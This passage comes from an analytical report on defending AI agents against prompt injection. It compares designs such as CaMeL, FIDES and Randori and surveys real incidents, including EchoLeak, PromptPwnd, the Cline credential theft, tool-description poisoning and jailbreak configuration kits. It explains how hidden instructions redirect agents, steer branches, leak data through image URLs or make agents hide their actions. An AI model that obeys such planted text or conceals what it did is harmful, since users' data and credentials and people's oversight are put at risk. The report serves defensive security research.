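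An agent can do more if it plans its actions before reading untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the model commits to two tool calls, one to read today's entries and then one to email them to John Doe. An attacker who hides instructions in a calendar invitation can still change what the email says, but can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the model chose the calls and the recipient before it read the invitation.

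The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as VAR1, and the privileged model can pass VAR1 to a tool without reading its contents.

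The privileged model can safely see a quarantined model's answers if they are simple enough. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. It can use a separate quarantined model to check each file and accept only "yes" or "no" in reply. An attacker can then get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but that file can't affect how the agent treats the others.

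### CaMeL and the address in Bob's email

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the list of calls with a program. Suppose the user writes, "Send the report to the address in Bob's email." A privileged model that has seen only this request and the descriptions of the tools writes something like this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = quarantined_model("Which address does Bob give?", email)
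report  = open_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An ordinary program called an interpreter runs these lines in order. It fetches the email, passes it to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `address`. The privileged model receives neither the email nor the address.

The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. A value inherits the labels of whatever went into it, so `address` has the same untrusted origin as the email. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call and its labels and then allows or denies the call.

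Suppose Bob's email contains an attacker's instruction for the agent to forward a month of mail, perhaps in a message that Bob quoted. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only produce text, which the interpreter stores as `address`. No line of the program forwards any mail, so the attack fails even without the labels. Untrusted content can't add steps to the program, a property known as control-flow integrity.

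A better attack supplies a false address. The program then runs as planned, with the attacker's address in the last line, and only the policy can stop it. A policy could block any message whose recipient comes from an untrusted source. Nikolaou and colleagues apply this rule to an almost identical program, in which the agent extracts Bob's address from a chat channel and messages him, and their checker rejects it. The rule blocks the true address as well as the false one, so the agent can't do what the user asked unless someone approves the address.

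A different policy allows the message if the recipient already has permission to read the report. If Bob has that permission under his work address, the policy lets the report go there and blocks the attacker's address. It would also block a new private address that Bob really uses. The attacker could still use a false address to divert the report to the wrong colleague, if that colleague has permission to read it. If the report is public, the policy blocks no address, so the attacker can divert it from Bob to anyone.

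Labels record where an address came from, not whether it is correct. If the true address and a false one would both come from the same email, a policy can distinguish them only by checking another source, such as the list of the report's readers.

### What the policies cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with its policies off and on, to measure how the policies affect legitimate work. They ran each task three times. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks with the policies on. The table shows how many runs succeeded when there was no attack.

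| Tasks | Model | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking | Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 6 of 16 |
| Slack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 6 of 21 |
| Travel | Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 9 of 20 |
| Office work | Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 28 of 40 |

Turning the policies on nearly halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Garby and colleagues cite a similar fall for TypeGuard, another system that enforces such policies, from 15 to 8 of the 21 Slack tasks. TypeGuard's developers say that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

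The policies seemed to add little security in Garby and colleagues' test, but the test probably understates how much they help. Across the two models, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 did with them on. The test used AgentDojo's fixed attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, by Garby and colleagues' count, the attack needs an action that the agent's program doesn't contain. The policies are there for the other 47, where the program already makes the kind of call the attacker wants and only the values need changing. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on those cases.

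One of the five successful attacks shows how a program can make control-flow integrity useless. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool and let the file's text select any of them. The attacker's file could then choose which tools the agent used without adding any steps to the program.

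Policies that check one tool call at a time can also miss errors in the program as a whole. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the entire program before any tool runs, and can enforce rules such as "whoever opens an incident ticket must close it or escalate it". They tested it on seven unsafe programs they wrote for an agent that assists security analysts. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express.

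### What planning blind costs

Some of the lost utility doesn't come from policies. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using five models. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to write the whole program before it saw any data. When a tool returned something unexpected and the task then needed an extra step, the program didn't include that step. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without adjusting for the change.

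Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model has to write code that handles the output without seeing an example. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time effort.

### Errors in the tracking

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter tracking labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several ways in which it fails to. In one, a program marks a customer as rich and removes the mark only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the mark as secret. The program can then send an outsider an email that depends on the mark, which reveals that the balance is high. In another, inserting an untrusted value into a longer text causes CaMeL to label the whole text as trusted.

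A third leak comes from retries. When a policy stops a program, CaMeL can try again through a loop outside the labelled part of the system. Whether the policy stopped a given attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and with enough attempts an attacker could learn all of it.

An outside attacker can't write the program, so they could exploit these errors only if the privileged model wrote a program that triggered them. Still, a design whose main appeal is its guarantee shouldn't have them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the interpreter's version of Python with a simpler language designed for security, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information goes.

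Garby and colleagues built such a language and proved by computer that its labels don't lose track of information in this way. Their agent, Randori, tests each program on a simulated copy of the tools until it works, then runs it on the real ones. Randori, using GPT-5.2 with the label checks on, completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on.

Randori gets much of this advantage from an exception called endorsement. The model that writes the program can declare in advance that it will trust a particular untrusted value, such as the payee named in a bill the user wants to pay. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 on one model and from 31 to 26 on another. But endorsement also let attacks succeed in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with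 a false request for payment. CaMeL's developers treat the same case as outside what their system is meant to prevent.

### When one agent gives orders to another

Large tasks often involve several agents, with one handing out work to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in such a system even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to summarize a database of job applicants and send the summary over Slack. The database contained a hidden order to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator never acted on the order, but it pasted the summary, with the order inside, into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole text as its user's request and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email.

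The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. They fix it by giving each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, 0.5% with CaMeL in each agent, and never in 949 attempts with the fix. On AssetOpsBench, the fix lowered utility by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

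### Labels without a fixed program

CaMeL is one of a family of methods called information-flow control, which label data and block certain combinations of data and action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies these methods to an agent that still chooses one step at a time. Its system, Microsoft's FIDES, labels everything in the model's context as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. After the model reads a stranger's email, the context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as sending mail to an outside address.

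An agent would be of little use if it lost its permissions after reading one email, so FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, as in the dual-model pattern, but only when reading them would change the context's label. If the model needs to know something about a hidden result, it can ask a quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format, such as "yes" or "no", so that the answer can't contain an instruction, though it can still be false.

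With its policies on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when it used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced utility by 6.3%. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, but rewording them wouldn't get them past the policies, which don't rely on recognising an attack. A cleverer attacker would have to find an error in the labels, and Garby and colleagues point out that FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets that influence which steps the agent takes.

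### Agents that use a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies advance planning to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such agents seem poorly suited to it, because they have to see a button before they can click on it. In the paper's design, a privileged model writes a program with branches for what might appear on the screen. At each point, the program calls a quarantined model to describe the screen, checks the description against a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible", and takes the matching branch. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of each program consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

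The researchers report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of a frontier model. They tested it on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, taken from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. The protected agent solved 62 of them (57%) at least once in five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The five-attempt result is useful only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt, and there may be no second attempt when an action is irreversible.

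The researchers report a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model. The protected agent, which used a frontier model for planning, solved 77 of 339 automatically graded tasks in up to three attempts, and UI-TARS alone solved 60. The protected agent solved 51 on one attempt, so the improvement depends on retries.

The guarantee is also narrower here. CaMeL's policies work because a call to `send_email` always means the same thing, but a click can delete a file or dismiss a notice, depending on what is under the cursor. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the policies out. An attacker still can't add steps to the program but can influence which branch it takes, an attack they call branch steering. In one example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The program has a branch for closing cookie banners, as almost any browsing program would, so the agent clicks the ad and lands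 on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but attacks got past both defenses.

### Proofs about when to withdraw a tool

Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, can be used to prove or disprove that a design prevents leaks. It compares the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that runs the same plan with the same safeguards, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't also learn from the reference agent.

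In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number and then summarises an email for her. The email contains an instruction to open a web address with the account number in it. The plan never opens a web page, so the reference agent reveals nothing, and the real agent is insecure if it obeys the email. A "fence" prevents this by withdrawing the web tool as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol proves that fencing off every tool an injection could call makes any plan secure, provided that the fence is in place by the first untrusted read and stays there, each injection makes a single call, and when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets.

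If the agent reads the email before raising the fence, an injection can still make it send out private data already in its memory, even if the fence goes up before the agent looks up any new secrets.

PlanTERS also finds that approvals are safer when they cover the exact text of a message. Suppose Alice approves a reply, but the approval permits the next outgoing message, whatever it contains. An injected instruction can use up the approval to send her private data, and the safeguard then blocks the reply she approved. If the approval covers only the exact text of her reply, the injection can't send anything else. An attacker who can measure when messages arrive might still learn whether the private data matches the reply, but that is a much smaller leak.

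Dongol reaches verdicts of this kind on 25 small agents and checks every verdict by computer, in a development of about 31,600 lines. But a safeguard that blocked every call would also count as secure, so the proofs don't show whether an agent is useful. They also cover only leaks, so they wouldn't rule out an injection that emptied the inbox without revealing anything.

A more serious restriction, which Dongol acknowledges, is that PlanTERS doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call, as in the ordinary agent loop. These agents have no plan fixed before they first read untrusted data, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. The agents people most want to trust with long, unpredictable jobs mostly use this loop.

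### Separating orders from data inside the model

The designs so far separate instructions from data outside the language model and leave the model itself unchanged. It might also be possible to build the separation into the model. A developer could give each word two embeddings, one for when it appears in an instruction and another for when it appears in data. The software would choose which one to use, so an attacker who controls only the text of an email could not produce the embeddings that mark an instruction.

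This would give the model a reliable signal of where each word came from, which ordinary role tags do not. It would not guarantee security by itself, because training would still determine whether the model uses the signal, and the model's later layers mix information from all the words. Such a model might be harder to fool, but testers would have to measure how much harder with adaptive attacks, as they would for any other model.

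Pant and colleagues exempt some stricter designs from their theorem. In one, separate networks process trusted and untrusted text and exchange information only through a narrow interface. In another, fixed rules inside the model keep untrusted text from affecting the parts that choose actions. Either could provide a guarantee, but the second has the same drawback as a plan written in advance, because the agent can't change its action when an email legitimately calls for a different one.

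### How much useful work fits

Costa and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of task helps to explain which jobs suit these designs. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task if the agent's data were d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

Sending today's schedule to John Doe is data-independent, because the agent should read the calendar and email the result whatever the calendar contains. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list. These designs can handle some data-dependent tasks by using a program with branches or a quarantined model that answers yes-or-no questions, but only when someone can foresee the possible cases.

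Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data, so they expect such assistants to lose little by planning in advance. CaMeL completed 70% of the office tasks in AgentDojo with its policies on, which partly supports this view. Debugging is much harder to plan in advance, because a coding agent has to read each error message before it can decide what to try next. That message may contain text that a stranger wrote.

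With its policies on, CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The share of real work that fits the design could be higher or lower. AgentDojo's short tasks and tidy tools favour planning in advance, but a stronger model would have written some of the failed programs correctly.

In one respect, the share is growing as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 percentage points with CaMeL, while the other three lost about 27 on average. Foerster and colleagues found that success at computer use depended mainly on the model that wrote the program. Better models foresee more of what might happen, so the loss from planning blind should continue to fall.

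More capable models may not complete more tasks when CaMeL's policies are on. GPT-5.2, MiMo-v2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ considerably in ability, yet each completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks (37.5%) with the policies on. With so few tasks, the exact match is partly luck. But similar scores would be expected if the policies forbid most of the remaining tasks outright, since even a more capable model can't complete a task that requires a forbidden step. Completing those tasks would require different policies, better labels or a person's approval.

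The designs also cost more to run. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on computer use, the version based on CaMeL used nearly twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The version based on FIDES used about 30 times as many, because it calls the planning model with the full history at every step.

Google has published CaMeL's code, and Microsoft has published a tutorial with code for FIDES. Employees of AI Sequrity Company, including CaMeL co-creator Ilia Shumailov, helped write both the computer-use and multi-agent extensions, so there is some commercial interest. OpenAI's coding agent, by contrast, uses the ordinary agent loop. Companies can adopt just parts of these designs, for instance by removing an agent's access to a few tools after it first reads untrusted content.

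### Letting untrusted facts back in

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolation discards information the agent needs, such as the genuine approval in their example of a refund email. They accept that separating instructions from data makes sense for simple uses, but expect it to limit more autonomous agents, whose work is largely responding to what other people tell them.

These systems still use some of what an email contains. CaMeL lets an email supply values and choose between branches, and FIDES lets it answer a question in a fixed format. In Randori, the planner decides which untrusted values to trust, and Garby and colleagues stress that it does so before reading anything an attacker could have written. An email about a refund can then influence whether the agent pays the refund, but not whether it also forwards the inbox.

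This only partly answers the objection. A program that pays whenever an email reports an approval will pay anyone who sends an email claiming one, just as Randori paid the false request in the file. The program could check the expense system instead, but that works only if somebody has recorded the approval there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such limits and recommend building agents for particular jobs, where the designer can decide in advance which untrusted facts may trigger which actions.

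## Attacks on agents in real use

Prompt injection often succeeds in laboratory tests but has done little documented harm outside them. Most of the injections researchers have found on public web pages are crude, and few are designed to steal anything. However, researchers have extracted private data and credentials from products in everyday use. Criminals have probably done less because most agents could not yet do much for them and older methods are still profitable. If so, the limited harm documented so far is a poor guide to what will happen when agents have more authority.

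### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the fullest count of prompt injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). A program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the attack. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

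About one page in 124,000 contains an injection, which the researchers call widespread. The affected hosts have 34 such pages each on average, so the page count mostly reflects decisions by a few hundred site operators. The operators wrote 81% of the injections. Only 220 injections, on 127 pages, came from users' comments and similar contributions. These are more worrying for someone whose agent visits only reputable sites, because a stranger can plant them there.

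To study a wider variety of injections, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They searched these specifically for injection phrases, so the additions can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The table sorts all 15,387 injections by apparent aim, and some have more than one.

| Apparent aim | What the text typically asks for | Injections | Hosts |
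|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | Random or endless output, occasionally a destructive command | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content | No reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose bots | A telltale word in a form or reply | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | A different task from the current one | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve a reputation | Praise for a product, a citation, support for a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
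| Steal data | The system's instructions or secrets | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 injections tried to steal data. Another 157, which the table counts as disruption, contained commands to do things like delete a database. Together these are about 1% of the total. Much of the rest comes from site owners who object to programs scraping their pages. Few people would call a forum an attacker for planting hidden text to unmask bots, though the technique is the same.

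About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. Just over half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Others were in tiny text or text the same colour as the background. The wording was repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections.

The search method explains some of that uniformity. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections tell the model to drop its current task, but they had searched largely for phrases that say this. The attacks that beat filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests often read like ordinary workplace notes, which this kind of search would miss. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. It also leaves out text inside images, most pages behind a login, and pages that show an injection only to AI agents. Many of the most serious demonstrations delivered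 the attack through private email, which isn't in Common Crawl.

Two-thirds of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. This shows that injections last, but not that they have become more common, because the researchers checked archived copies only of pages that had an injection in October 2025. The comparison omits pages whose owners had removed an injection by then.

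### How well these injections work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They supplied each page in four formats and asked the models to summarise it, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for commercial models such as GPT.

The highest rate, 8%, was for small models that received the page as plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so the injection looks like part of the article. Rates were lower when the models received the page's full code, partly because the code was too long for some of them to produce a usable summary. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

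These rates are far below those of the strongest laboratory attacks, but they don't show that real agents are safer than laboratory ones. Most of the injections are fixed strings that nobody had adapted to a particular target. The models also had no tools, so the test could measure whether an injection changed a summary but not whether it could make an agent send or delete anything.

### Counts from Google and Check Point

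Google searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, using monthly editions of two to three billion pages each. A program looked for known phrases, Google's Gemini model judged the intent of each candidate, and people checked the results. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute count, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000.

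The rest of Google's findings resemble those of Khodayari and colleagues. Google found pranks, requests to promote a business, and a page that lured AI agents to another page that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but Google considered them unsophisticated. It attributed most of what it saw to individual site owners experimenting or joking, and found no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

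According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts the security company observed. That is over a thousand times the share of Common Crawl pages with injections, but prompts and pages are too different for the comparison to mean much.

Check Point's figure is also an indirect measure. The company treats length as a sign of indirect injection because attacks hidden in documents tend to be longer than typed ones, but a typed jailbreak can be long too. In another article, Check Point says only that the increase is "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine. A chart in that article shows the detection rate by payload size, so the 1% may be a share of long prompts only.

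False alarms could also account for some of the detections. Khodayari and colleagues' reviewers rejected 57% of the matches in Common Crawl, and Google found that simple searches mostly turned up educational material. If a detector wrongly flagged one prompt in 200, false alarms would make up half of a 1% detection rate. Check Point doesn't give an error rate with the figure. A constant error rate probably can't explain a fivefold increase in two months, but a change in the product, its customers or the length of ordinary prompts could have contributed.

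### Demonstrations on working products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) recounts that an attacker could send an employee an email that made Copilot silently extract confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Security, which disclosed the flaw in June 2025, showed that the email stayed in the inbox until the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. Copilot then put private data into the web address of an image, and the employee's software sent the data out by requesting the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

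Copilot had what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes this as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In EchoLeak, the request for an image provided the way to communicate with the outside.

SmarterArticles also describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. An add-on that offered a random fact of the day changed its own description after installation. The new description contained instructions to misuse a separate WhatsApp tool, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker. Asking the user to approve each new tool would not have helped, because the user had already approved the WhatsApp tool.

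In December 2025, Aikido Security disclosed a group of flaws called PromptPwnd in the automated pipelines that developers use to test and publish software. Some of these pipelines pass bug reports, which anyone can submit, to an AI agent that has access to the project's credentials. Rein Daelman of Aikido hid instructions in a bug report and submitted it to the project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The agent leaked access tokens for Gemini, GitHub and Google Cloud. Google fixed the problem within four days.

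Four more disclosures followed within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) attributes them all to the same flaw, but at least one wasn't a prompt injection. Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, waited for the user to click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that the click was genuine. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had turned on the "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently.

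This attack exploited an ordinary software bug in the extension and did not use hostile text to mislead the model, so even a model immune to prompt injection would have been exposed. Anthropic could fix the bug by checking where clicks come from. Another of the July attacks involved poisoned memory, in which an agent stores hostile content and may act on it in a later session. That is closer to prompt injection, and it could still work after the original email or web page is removed.

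### Cases of actual harm

One of the clearest cases of harm involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report's title could make that agent run commands, and that an attacker could then obtain the credentials for publishing Cline. Someone else soon used stolen credentials to publish an altered version of Cline that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

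OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the damage was small compared with what an attacker could have done with the same access. The underlying mistake, as with PromptPwnd, was letting an agent run commands while it read text from strangers. Confinement would have addressed it, because an agent that sorts bug reports doesn't need to run commands.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was much larger, at about $6.3 billion. It involved an AI tool, but it is unclear whether it also involved prompt injection. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's investigation. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer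 a job at an invented company and, after several interviews, sent a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer, "together with an internal AI tool", to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises withdrawals. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

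The attackers controlled an employee's computer, so they could presumably give the AI tool orders as that employee. That would be misuse of stolen access, which better separation of instructions from data wouldn't prevent. The account doesn't describe the tool reading and obeying hostile text, so on present evidence the theft doesn't count as a prompt injection. It does show that thieves will use a company's AI tool if it helps them reach something valuable.

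In other prominent cases, the attackers used AI themselves. Check Point Research describes an attacker who used a coding agent to breach several Mexican government agencies. Tech Times mentions an agent that compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries. In neither account did hostile text hijack a victim's agent.

### Tools for criminals

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents. The best-described product on sale, however, is a configuration file for removing a coding agent's safety restrictions rather than an injection tool. Coding agents load such files at the start of every session and treat their contents as authoritative. Check Point Research found ready-made versions for sale on criminal forums. The attacker in the Mexican case wrote hacking instructions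 into a file of this kind once, and the agent followed them in every later session.

Buyers of these kits use them to jailbreak their own agents. The same method could work as an indirect injection if an attacker placed a hostile configuration file in a project that someone else's agent opens. The main difference is how the file is delivered, so criminals could probably adapt the kits quickly.

However, a product advertised on a criminal forum may not work well. Check Point Research also describes the decline of WormGPT and similar chatbots built for crime. Serious criminals came to see them as technically weak, and most went back to mainstream models. An advertisement for an injection tool is therefore evidence of demand, but only weak evidence that the tool can hijack a well-defended agent.

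### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) review for the second quarter of 2026 covers 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Tech Times reports that the reviewers scored each agent on its attack surface (the number of ways an attacker can reach it), its blast radius (the damage it could do if someone took it over, given its permissions and access to data) and the strength of its defences.

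Eleven per cent of the agents fell into a category called "Fortified Leaders", which combines a large attack surface with strong defences. Tech Times reported this under the headline "Only 11% Survive a Single Hostile Document", but the article doesn't describe anyone giving the agents a hostile document. The 11% isn't a survival rate, because the category excludes well-defended agents whose attack surface is small because strangers can hardly reach them.

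Coding agents and agents that operate a computer scored worst, with the largest attack surfaces and blast radii and the weakest defences. The first two scores follow almost directly from the agents' purpose, which requires them to read unfamiliar material and act on it with broad access. The review is more useful as a survey of exposure, because it shows that agents with considerable authority are already on the market but can't show how often attacks on them would succeed.

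### Hidden attacks and inflated figures

The harm could be greater than the public record suggests. A hijacked agent acts with its user's permissions, so a log may show only that an authorised assistant sent an email. Attackers can also get the agent to hide what it did, as many did in Gray Swan's 2025 competition.

A company that discovers a theft may not learn at once that an AI tool played a part. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, attributed it to a compromised laptop and did not mention an AI tool. The tool's role became known four days later. Check Point Research found a similar problem with attacks carried out by AI. In most of the cases it studied, the AI's role was discovered through the attackers' mistakes or the AI company's monitoring, not by the victim.

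If criminals were regularly emptying bank accounts through prompt injection, some victims would probably have complained publicly. Theft of documents could go unnoticed for much longer, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it isn't happening.

Commercial interests, by contrast, give some companies a reason to overstate the threat. Check Point and Manifold sell security products or services and benefit when customers worry about AI agents. Google sells security services too, but it also wants people to trust Gemini. News coverage can exaggerate companies' findings further. AI News reported Google's findings as a warning that web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents. Google had described attempts, most of them unsophisticated, and had not reported that any agent obeyed one.

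### Why the known harm is still modest

One explanation is that attacks are much harder outside the laboratory. Real attackers usually know less about their targets than testers do, and each attempt risks detection. Companies also fix published flaws, as Google did within four days of Aikido's disclosure, so a demonstrated attack may no longer work by the time a criminal copies it.

Determined researchers have broken into several working products, but the public web contains few signs that criminals have been trying to do the same. Failed injections stay on web pages where anyone can find them, so if criminals had made many serious attempts and failed, Google and Khodayari and colleagues should have found more than a handful of attempts at theft. However, serious attackers may prefer email or pages that only their targets see, and a search of the public web would miss those attempts.

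The other explanation is that agents have had too little authority to be worth attacking. Google partly agrees. It says that compromised AI systems often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably, and it expects more attacks as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper.

Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 hostile emails and one in a thousand hijacks an agent. If the ten hijacked agents can only write misleading summaries, the criminal earns little or nothing. If each can make a $500 payment without approval, the criminal earns $5,000. The attack is equally difficult in both cases but earns far more in the second, so owners of agents that can make payments can learn almost nothing about their own risk from a period with few attacks on agents that only write summaries.

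Attackers' choice of targets gives this explanation some support. Most injections on the web are meant for scrapers and search tools, which can do little except read. The rare attempts to steal data or run commands mainly target customer-support agents, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that these agents may have access to customers' data and company systems. The attack on Cline went through an agent that could run commands and gave a route to the credentials used for publishing. The numbers are small, but they fit a pattern in which attackers try harder when an agent can do more.

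Agents' lack of authority can't fully explain why known thefts through prompt injection are still rare, because coding agents already run commands and handle credentials on many developers' computers. Criminals may have easier options. The Binance thieves spent five months on malware and fake job interviews and took $6.3 billion. Anyone who can do that has little need to master a less reliable technique, at least until agents can move money or companies get better at stopping the older methods.

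The evidence favours low returns over technical difficulty, though not decisively. To settle the question, it would help to know how many serious attempts have been made against agents that can already make payments or publish software, and what share succeeded. Neither Google's report nor Check Point's summary includes such a count.

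## How fast agents are being given authority

If criminals have mostly ignored prompt injection because hijacked agents could do little for them, they should become more interested as agents gain authority. Coding agents have been given the most authority so far. Anthropic's Claude Code now runs commands by default without a person approving each one. The biggest consumer agents still ask before every purchase. Several large American banks try to keep outside agents out of their customers' accounts, while the broker Robinhood lets agents trade and spend without approval for each transaction.

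### What consumer agents may do without asking

OpenAI gave its early agents little freedom. According to the May 2025 system card for o3 Operator, which worked through a web browser, the agent had to refuse the riskiest tasks and get the user's confirmation before finalising a transaction. It could use sites such as email only in a supervised "Watch Mode". ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, still needed active supervision to send email and permission to buy anything, PC Gamer reported.

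On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that work with nobody watching. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between chats, for instance checking flat listings or watching for a rise in the user's internet bill. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that a Dot can also fill in logins from a password manager, with permission. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. A personal Dot originally required a subscription of at least $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan, and they are on by default for its Enterprise customers.

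A Dot can't complete a purchase by itself. The user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026). For other actions, users set what their Dots may do on their own, and a separate check runs before a Dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Whether a Dot sends an email without asking therefore seems to depend partly on the user's settings.

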